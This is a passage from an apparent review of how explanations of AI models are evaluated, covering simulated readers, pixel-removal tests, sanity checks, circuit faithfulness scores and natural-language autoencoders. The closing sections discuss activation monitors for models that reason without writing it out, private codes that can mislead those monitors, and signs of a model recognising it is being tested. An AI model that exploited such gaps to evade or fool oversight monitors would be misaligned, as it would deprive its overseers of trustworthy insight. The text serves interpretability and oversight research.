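The choice of follow-ups matters a great deal, because some ask about things the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. If the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using real records from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff departures, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each follow-up is another record that differs from the original in at most two features.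 They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by between 4 and 11 percentage points, which gives an NSG between 11% and 37%. The average NSG was 43% on the diabetes records but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. Larger models gave more helpful explanations up to a modest size, and beyond that there was no clear trend.

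Explanations left all five readers with the wrong prediction in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved. This apparent hidden bias wasn't typical. On the income records, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, and no more common when sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

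Some of the remaining error arises because models answer inconsistently. Qwen3-32B's explanations reached an NSG of 36%, but even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach only 78%, because the model doesn't always give that answer.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave a higher NSG in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so nearly nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

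Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading Llama 3's chain of thought improved a language model's predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and its predictions of other models by 18 points. A chain of thought can teach the reader how to do the task, and a reader who knows the right answer can predict any model that is usually right. Hase and Bansal's balancing guards against this, but Hong and Roth drew their follow-up questions at random.

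Fluency contributed little in that experiment. Quoting the sentence that mattered most to the answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the same evidence as smoother prose, the improvement was only about 2 points.

### Can a simulated reader replace a person?

Mayne and colleagues' experiments used simulated readers instead of people to make predictions. Simulated readers cost little and can answer thousands of questions, but the results depend on how closely their predictions match those people would make.

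Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small neural networks as simulated readers, using the same information that participants in a study would see. In one task, the reader had to predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The simulated reader was right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 65% with SHAP and 60% with no explanation. For people, in groups of 20, the figures were 69%, 41% and 49%. In another task, the reader had to detect whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. SHAP worked better than LIME on this task for both the simulated reader and people.

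The simulation identified the useful method each time but greatly overestimated how much it would help people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues recommend using the simulation to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, takes the same position, because cognitive biases also affect human decisions.

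Language models can agree more closely with human readers under some conditions. In a study by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation logically implied almost as much as people agreed with one another (0.49 compared with 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But those people had passed a qualifying exam and followed written rules.

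With fewer rules, simulated readers matched people much less closely. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In a larger test with three explained models, language models acting as readers gained about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the reader. On the questions that people also answered, the simulated reader gave the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The simulated readers also first decided whether they could infer an answer, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often.

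The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, because people who feel much surer but are barely more accurate may rely on a model when they shouldn't. A test that measures only a simulated reader's accuracy would not detect this rise. It would also not detect the overload in the apartment experiments, because a program with the eight-feature formula could do the arithmetic perfectly.

Testing an explanation on a simulated reader can show that it contains usable information, but not that people will be able to use it. This limitation matters less when the intended reader is an AI agent, as in AuditBench, because the simulated reader is then similar to the real one.

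### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues searched a database for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "user feedback" or "human experiment", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had carried one out.

The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and did not include the phrase "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users.

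The existing experiments vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many recruited students to judge explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and several relied on just two or three specialists.

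## Does removing parts of an input give a fair test?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare attribution maps with automatic removal tests, such as the deletion and insertion curves.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that removal tests can be seriously misleading, because a network can fail largely because it has never seen images with pixels removed. They used ResNet-50, which labels 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and these labelled 63.5% correctly. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to label the photographs.

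An output can fall after a removal for two reasons. The network may have lost information it relied on, or the altered image may be an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those the network was trained on. Although this problem affects every map, a comparison between maps may still be unfair, because each map removes different pixels and so produces different unusual images. How much these images differ from the training data also depends on what the tester puts in the gaps.

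### Rankings that change with the replacement value

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 ways of replacing pixels. The replacements included fixed colours (such as black or the dataset's average colour), random noise, pixels shuffled within the image, and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement used, and was just as unreliable on a vision transformer. Researchers could therefore make a new method look better by choosing the replacement that favours it.

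Deep networks are complicated enough that this might seem to be an accident of how they work. But Picard and colleagues show that the same thing happens with a linear model:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Their first proposition covers replacing removed features with zero. In a linear model, setting feature i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ for the rest of the deletion curve, so removing the features with the largest wᵢxᵢ first gives the best deletion score. Gradient-times-input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, ranks features in this order. Integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion produce the same ranking, so all four methods achieve the optimal deletion score.

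In the second proposition, the tester "removes" a feature by adding random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise averages ½, so it changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value was. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best order puts the largest weights first, which makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. Their proof has a sign error, because adding noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, while the deletion test gives better scores when the output falls. The proposition is true if the tester subtracts the noise instead. Either way, the best order depends only on the weights, so their main point still holds.

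For f = 3x₁ + x₂, the input (1, 5) gives an output of 8. The plain gradient ranks x₁ first because the gradients are 3 and 1, while gradient-times-input ranks x₂ first because the products are 3 and 5.

| How the tester removes a feature | Outputs if x₁ goes first | Outputs if x₂ goes first | Better order on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | x₂ first, as in gradient-times-input |
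| Subtract noise averaging ½ | 8, 6.5, 6 | 8, 7.5, 6 | x₁ first, as in the plain gradient |
| Add noise averaging ½ | 8, 9.5, 10 | 8, 8.5, 10 | x₂ first, the reverse of the plain gradient |

Both maps are correct about this model. A small change to x₁ affects the output more than the same change to x₂, and x₂ contributes more than it would if it were zero. The maps measure different things, and the tester's choice of replacement value determines which one scores better.

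### Why insertion looks more stable

On ResNet50, the ranking of methods by insertion changed much less with the replacement value than the ranking by deletion did. This stability must come from something about deep networks, because in the linear model insertion depends on the replacement value just as deletion does. It is therefore a weaker reason to prefer insertion than it seems.

Picard and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how far each partly replaced image was from the training data. They compared the network's activations for each image with those for the most similar training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

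Insertion therefore mostly gives high scores to maps that restore a recognisable input in the fewest steps. A map that restores a recognisable patch early will probably score well with almost any replacement value, whether or not the network relied on that patch most. The rankings' agreement with one another is not evidence that they are right. They were also somewhat less stable on the vision transformer.

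A network may still find evidence for a class in an image whose original content has all been replaced. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 images made entirely of replacement values, it assigned some of them to a class with high confidence. Values that removed more information also made the images less familiar, so none of the standard values did well at both removing information and keeping images familiar.

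Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to make the ranking of attribution methods more stable. This worked in an earlier test with six methods, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 replacement values, the ranking still changed with the replacement value. Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over black, grey and blurred replacements. This prevents anyone from reporting only the replacement that gives the best score, but the average still depends on which replacements are included.

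### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called *ROAR*, for "remove and retrain", which retrains the network on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. They compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets, then replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour. They train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy, which should fall further when the maps are better.

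The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better on this test than removing pixels at random or using an edge detector, which ignores the network. Without retraining, all three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad didn't beat random removal either, but two of its variants easily did. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

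ROAR takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets, which meant making 540 altered datasets and training five networks on each, or 2,700 networks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on CIFAR10, a collection of small images, because of the computation required.

The more basic problem is that the maps describe the original network, while the test measures retrained ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may have ignored those pixels, or the image may contain the same information elsewhere.

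Suppose X-rays from a cancer centre have both a timestamp and a hospital tag, and a network relies only on the timestamp. A correct map highlights the timestamp. After ROAR removes it, the retrained network can learn to use the tag and be just as accurate, so the correct map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR more as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

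Hooker and colleagues present an experiment in favour of ROAR that illustrates the difference, though I interpret it differently. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 unrelated features first in line for removal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

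But all 16 features also shared a source of random noise, about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 unrelated features to estimate this noise and subtract it. The simplest version has two features:

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The best model computes x₁ − x₂, so it fails without x₂, even though x₂ alone is useless for predicting the label. The model that Hooker and colleagues trained almost certainly used the 12 features in this way, so the test without retraining correctly showed that it depended on them. ROAR also correctly showed that a different model could work without them.

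ROAR also favours smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the network or the data, so the changes could not have added information about the network. ROAR scores often improved anyway, which Song and colleagues attribute to a bias towards blurry masks. A retrained network can presumably work out an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. They found the same pattern in ROAD, a later variant of ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its ROAR results level with the best.

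### More natural replacements

Image generators can fill a gap so convincingly that the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Picard and colleagues object to using them in this test. They give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the tester removes it. Because the rest of the image shows a dog in a snowy place, the generator fills the gap with snow again. The network's output barely changes, and the correct map gets a bad score. If a map highlighted the dog instead, the generator might replace the dog with more snow, which would strengthen the evidence for "husky".

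The generator can also hide differences between maps. In another of their examples, one method removed scattered pixels and another removed structured regions. The generator rebuilt almost the same image from both, so the two methods would get similar deletion scores.

They fit the replacement to the network by searching for an image that produces zero activations in the second-to-last layer, so that the class scores come only from the last layer's constants. To keep the image similar to real photographs, they hold the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only how the frequencies line up. They made such images for nine networks, and the results looked very different from one another, which supports their view that no single colour is blank for every network.

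This replacement removed information more efficiently than the standard values while keeping the images closer to the training data. But the search may not find the best replacement image, and inserting a patch of that image still breaks up the surrounding photograph. The better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

Li and Ting avoid altered inputs by using only a real dataset and the network's predictions on it. They define an attribution as valid only if the distribution of the data supports it, which rules out explanations built from synthetic inputs. A feature scores highly if its value is common among inputs with the same predicted class and rare among the rest.

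However, the method can't separate features that occur together. If the timestamp appears mainly on X-rays that the network classifies as cancer, the timestamp will get a high score even if the network ignores it. Finding out which of two such features a network uses requires testing it on an input that has only one of them, and any such input will be unusual. I don't think a removal test can avoid unfamiliar inputs completely and still show which features the network uses.

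### Keeping the amount of information equal

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) try to fix a further problem with tests on language models. They start from a "soft" removal test, which other researchers designed to produce less unnatural inputs than deleting the top-ranked words. The tester keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and sets the numbers that represent the other words to zero. One version of the score is higher when the model's output stays closer to the original.

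A map that gives every word a high attribution keeps more words, so it scores better without being more accurate. On film reviews with Llama 3.1, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132. Four gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and scored between 0.086 and 0.089.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that each map keeps the same expected share of the words:

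(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

The attributions of the m words are s₁ to sₘ, and π is the share to keep. A map that gives two words attributions of 0.8 and 0.4 keeps 60% of them on average. To keep 40% instead, the exponent α must be 2, because the squares, 0.64 and 0.16, average 0.4. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve.

With this correction, random attributions had the worst average on both Llama and Mistral. In a second version of the test, which removes the high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random attributions still beat three of the eight methods on Llama and two on Mistral. On a set of short film reviews, most methods beat random attributions only when at least half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods rank the top words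 badly.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that a sentence with some of its words zeroed may still differ from any real text.

### Training a method to win the test

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion, as Schinagl and colleagues did earlier that year. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the map-making network to raise the probability of the original class. After training, the network makes a map in about four milliseconds.

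These maps averaged 0.494 on insertion minus deletion across four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. They ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16.

The case for this approach depends on insertion and deletion curves measuring faithfulness. If they do, the ranking with the best score is by definition the most faithful, and searching for it directly is more principled than using a rule of thumb and hoping that it scores well.

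Møller and colleagues also prove that the ranking with the largest insertion area identifies the best set of pixels of every size for preserving the output, provided that each best set contains all the smaller ones. For example, the best set of ten pixels must lie inside the best set of eleven. They accept that many real networks probably don't meet this condition, but argue that anyone who presents a single map of importance is assuming it.

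The toy model f = max(a, b) + 0.5c, with the input (1, 0.9, 1), meets the condition for keeping features but not the condition for removing them. The best single feature to keep is a, and the best pair is a and c. Removing c causes the largest drop of any single feature, but the pair that causes the largest drop is a and b, which doesn't include c.

As a result, two rankings tie for the best deletion score, 0.883. One is c, a, b and the other is a, b, c, so c is the most important feature in one and the least important in the other. If the best score defines faithfulness, both are the most faithful ranking of the same model, and a reader still doesn't know how important c is. (Møller and colleagues treat deletion as the mirror image of insertion, but their formula removes the lowest-ranked features first, whereas the usual test removes the highest-ranked first.)

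They answer the objection about replacement values with a test on another classifier, ConvNeXt. Their method, RISE and integrated gradients ranked in the same order whether the removed parts were replaced with noise, black or blur. But the test covers only three methods, and the replacements are the same ones used in training. Their method's lead over RISE also shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur.

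*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar result. Its method optimises a score for how well the top-ranked parts preserve the output, and it scored well in a trial with one photograph. The paper treats this only as evidence that the optimisation works on that type of network.

Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that a top score can be misleading. They optimised a separate map for each image, using only the insertion score. On ResNet50, these maps scored 0.849 on insertion, compared with 0.566 for the best established method, but their deletion score of 0.207 was worse than that of any other method in the comparison.

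They then tried the method on completely black images, which contain no evidence for any class. On five convolutional image classifiers and one transformer, the optimised patterns made the network output the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of cases. The evidence came from the optimiser's choice of which pixels to replace.

For each original photograph, Zhang and McMillan also identified the internal channels that mattered most to the network's prediction, then repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off. The optimised maps kept about 80% of their score, while maps from the other methods kept between 36% and 46%. The pixels in the optimised maps therefore produced the right label largely through other parts of the network.

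They greatly reduced the problem by blocking any step of the optimisation that moved the network's activations further from their values on the original photograph. With the strictest version of this rule, the requested class appeared on only 0.1% of black images. The insertion score on ResNet50 fell to 0.590, still higher than any established method's.

Møller and colleagues train with several replacement values and don't optimise each map on the image it explains, so their maps may be less open to this kind of cheating. Running their method on black images would test this directly.

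## Can an explanation score well and still misdescribe the model?

Black images are one possible control for an explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used another, which works on ordinary photographs. They kept the photograph the same and erased what the network had learned.

### Attribution maps of untrained networks

Adebayo and colleagues worried that people often chose between attribution methods by visual appeal. An edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using any network, produces images very similar to some methods' maps.

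The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" starts with a trained network and a map meant to show which parts of a photograph influenced its output. The test replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and makes the map again, then does the same to each earlier layer in turn, down to the input. By the end, the network has the same structure but retains nothing it learned. If the map still looks the same, it doesn't depend on the network's training and can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

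They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels. It classifies more than 95% of its training pictures correctly but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

To compare two maps, they ranked each map's pixels by attribution and correlated the rankings, once with the attributions' signs and once without. They also used two measures of visual similarity, one of which compares the maps' edges.

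The plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird's outline stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation. The correlation stayed high if signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

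Both methods multiply by the pixel's own value, so the map can depend more on the picture than on the network. Suppose a picture has six pixels, four black (0) and two white (1). Gradient-times-input gives the black pixels an attribution of 0 in any network. Suppose the gradients at the white pixels are 0.6 and 0.3 in the trained network and −0.2 and 0.5 in the random one. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.92 if signs are ignored and −0.20 if they are kept. A display that shows only the size of each attribution therefore makes the networks look very similar, even though the first white pixel counts for the label in the trained network and against it in the random one.

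Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from a trained network and a random one may both be right. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network may well respond to it, as a trained one should. Their maps can then look alike even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the middle, which may cause the same problem.

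They therefore designed tasks in which training should change what the network responds to. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a group of classes that included espresso but not baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, half of the digits had lost their bottom half and the network had to identify them. Guided backpropagation's map of an intact digit then differed clearly from the map for a random network.

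Yona and Greenfeld argue that a fair test should average over the tasks that a picture could have come from:

effect of training on the map of x = Σₜ (map for the network trained on task t − map for the random network) × Pr(t | x)

In the digit example, ordinary digit recognition and the invented cut-digit task are assumed to be equally common. The cut-digit task produces an intact digit only half the time, so for an intact digit the ordinary task has a weight of ⅔ and the cut-digit task ⅓. If the map doesn't change on the ordinary task, the total effect is a third of the change on the cut-digit task. That effect is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network, but it is little help to someone with an ordinary digit classifier, because the map would look much the same if the classifier had learned nothing.

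Yona and Greenfeld's new evidence also consists of example maps that they judged by eye, a habit Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Guided backpropagation had also failed Yang and Kim's test, although their pictures also gave a network two things to respond to. The method may work on some tasks, but users can't easily tell which.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method explains the network. A method that computed attributions by scrambling the network's weights would pass, because its attributions would change completely with new weights, but they would explain nothing. Yona and Greenfeld also think the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

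Their objection also applies to the sparse autoencoder features that scored well on untrained language models. The descriptions of those features may be accurate, but a high score is not evidence that a model learned the feature.

### Circuits that score higher and behave worse

Giving a model random weights is an extreme change. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model unchanged and compared pairs of circuits with the same number of connections to test whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was actually better.

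To score a circuit, a tester replaces the activations outside it. The components inside the circuit take some of their inputs from those activations, so the replacement also changes what they compute. Geng and colleagues call this *context distortion*.

The toy model f = max(a, b) + 0.5c shows how this can change a ranking. For the input (1, 0.9, 1), the output is 1.5. Compare a "circuit" that keeps only a with one that keeps only c:

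| What replaces the missing features | Output keeping only a | Output keeping only c | Closer to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.0 | 0.5 | a |
| Values from another input, (0.2, 0.9, 0) | 1.0 | 1.4 | c |

With zeros, only a can supply the maximum, but with values from the other input, b supplies most of it and a adds little.

Geng and colleagues scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They also counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, and called the circuit that agreed more often the better one. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the worse one has the higher score.

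The first experiment used circuits that earlier researchers had published, rather than searching for new ones. Each edited version swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others, keeping the circuit the same size. In one task, GPT-2 completes a range of years, so that a range starting in 1732 ends with a number above 32. The experiment measured valid endings for this task, not agreement with the model. With resampling, which takes the replacement activations from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits. With zeros as the replacements, it misranked 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score gave a valid ending 25.5 percentage points less often, on average.

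However, Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zeros and resampling often rank the same two circuits in opposite orders, but not which order is right. Someone who trusted zeros could count the same pairs as errors of resampling.

Ten small models with known mechanisms, from the InterpBench benchmark, provide better evidence against replacing activations with zeros. In one of these models, using zeros misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an edited version. The version wrongly ranked higher matched the full model's answers less often, by an average of 61 percentage points. The known circuit matched 99.9% of those answers, so errors that large must have favoured the edited version. With resampling, only 1.1% of the comparisons were misranked.

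Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method found. These are the results with resampling on the four tasks that use ordinary trained language models:

| Method | How it chooses connections | Misranked pairs | Average loss in misranked pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates the effect of each connection from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 |
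| EAP-IG | Does the same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | Removes connections on the basis of activation patching | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | Learns by optimisation which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 |

These losses are small. On the names task, each circuit is tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations each, so a difference of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these comparisons, so some of the misranked pairs are probably equally good circuits whose results differ by chance. This may be why EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate. Its circuits for the names and the years scored about 98% and almost 100% on the behaviour test, so there was little difference between them to measure.

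The two measures can also disagree when neither is wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, so its probabilities are close to the model's but its top answer is different. Another gives 90% and 10%, which is the right answer with far too high a probability. Geng and colleagues measure the difference between probabilities with the KL divergence, which is about 0.0008 for the first circuit and 0.49 for the second. A researcher who cares about more than the top answer could reasonably prefer the first.

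Geng and colleagues also tried two other faithfulness scores, based on the gap between right and wrong answers. Among the discovered circuits for the four ordinary tasks, all three scores were higher for the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, which include zeros and average activations as replacements. In 144 of these cases, less than 1% of all comparisons, the loss was at least five points. The serious errors with zeros are therefore well established, while the errors with resampling on discovered circuits are mostly between circuits that behave almost alike.

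To test whether context distortion causes the errors, they selected 100 misranked pairs that differed by at least half a point and stayed misranked on new prompts. They put the full model's own activations back into some of the replaced connections and scored both circuits again. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, counting a set only if it corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. They found such a set for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring the activations at about 5% of the places where outside signals enter was enough. These places were typically the inputs to a single component.

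The result is good evidence that the replaced inputs affect the ranking. Even with resampling, restoration corrected 49 of 50 pairs. The result is weaker evidence about the circuits, because a search with 50 attempts can find activations that happen to help one circuit more than the other. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored activations may contain information the circuit would not compute by itself, and that a circuit can match all the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produced them.

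### Text that identifies an activation without describing it

Unlike a circuit, the text from a natural-language autoencoder is not made of the network's own parts, and checking it has become more urgent. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which Lindsey gives as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

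The two halves of a natural-language autoencoder are the *verbaliser*, which writes the text, and the *reconstructor*, which turns it into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. Training adjusts both to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

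A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The scoring formula doesn't include the text itself. Suppose an autoencoder has only two activations to describe, and correctly writes "cooking" for one and "football" for the other. If the two words were swapped in both the verbaliser and the reconstructor, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but every description would be false. The reconstructor could still identify each activation from the text, even though the text no longer described it.

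Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by other means. They first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages the model had been reading. During the main training, they penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in which Claude was told to write summaries containing only false statements about each passage. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, although a judge found that 99.3% of its claims were wrong about the passage. An autoencoder with ordinary summaries reached 0.70.

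The ordinary autoencoder was not very accurate either. Its share of true claims fell from 21% at the start of the main training to 7.6% at the end, while its reconstructions improved. (A false claim about a passage could still be a true claim about the model, if the model had misread the passage, but that is unlikely to explain so many errors.)

Training removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor. When every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", that sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training, because it was the same every time and took up space without helping to identify anything. A false statement can survive training if it varies with the passage, since it then helps the reconstructor tell passages apart.

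A few true words may also account for most of an explanation's score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and an autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter in the texts from a published autoencoder for the same Qwen model. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and rebuilt the activation from the altered text. The original texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general topic.

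Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound, because the method can miss claims that matter. In a check using a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Even so, a high reconstruction score is almost no evidence of whether a particular name or number in the text is right.

In a second experiment, Dingeto used passages made by filling slots in a template, so the contents of each activation were known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and the reconstructor developed *private codes*, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In one run, the code was in a slot for a detail the model had not yet read, so the wording could not have been based on that detail.

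A reconstructor trained separately from the pair exposed these codes. Between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded slots affected the original reconstructor's output, but only 8% to 23% affected the independent one's. True claims that had affected the original reconstruction still affected the new one. Private codes have so far appeared in small artificial models. The published Qwen autoencoder failed differently, mostly because the specific facts were missing from the activation.

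Dingeto's remedy changes the model instead of the autoencoder. Extra predictors are trained together with the model to keep chosen facts easy to recover from its activations. In the artificial models, explanations from new autoencoders then gave those facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time. But a separate classifier applied to the activations scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the remedy. The check covers only facts chosen in advance, and the explanations describe the altered model, not the original.

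### Independent checks on the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details in the explanations usually fit the theme of the passage, such as the name of the wrong king from the right dynasty. They also found that claims repeated at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They read the explanations for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, and then look for other evidence.

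An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and explanations of the model suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. Those faulty data exist whether or not the explanations accurately described what the model represented.

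*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* contrasts the reconstruction score with an intervention test. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the Texas feature to find the capital, the answer should not have changed in this way. A reconstruction score provides no such check on an explanation, because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbaliser and can learn to use its mistakes.

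Researchers can also use autoencoder texts to intervene on a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a text suggesting that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed it to mention a mouse, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference between the two to Claude's real activation. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, editing a text about whether even numbers would earn a reward changed the model's choices.

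The experiments show that the activation affects the output, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that they don't establish what the activation represents. It could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit might change the model's choices in each case. Similarly, texts suggesting that a model knows it is being tested are more common for test conversations and rarer when researchers make the tests more realistic, but this pattern would also appear if the activation only recorded how artificial the prompt looked.

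### Better reconstructions, worse audits

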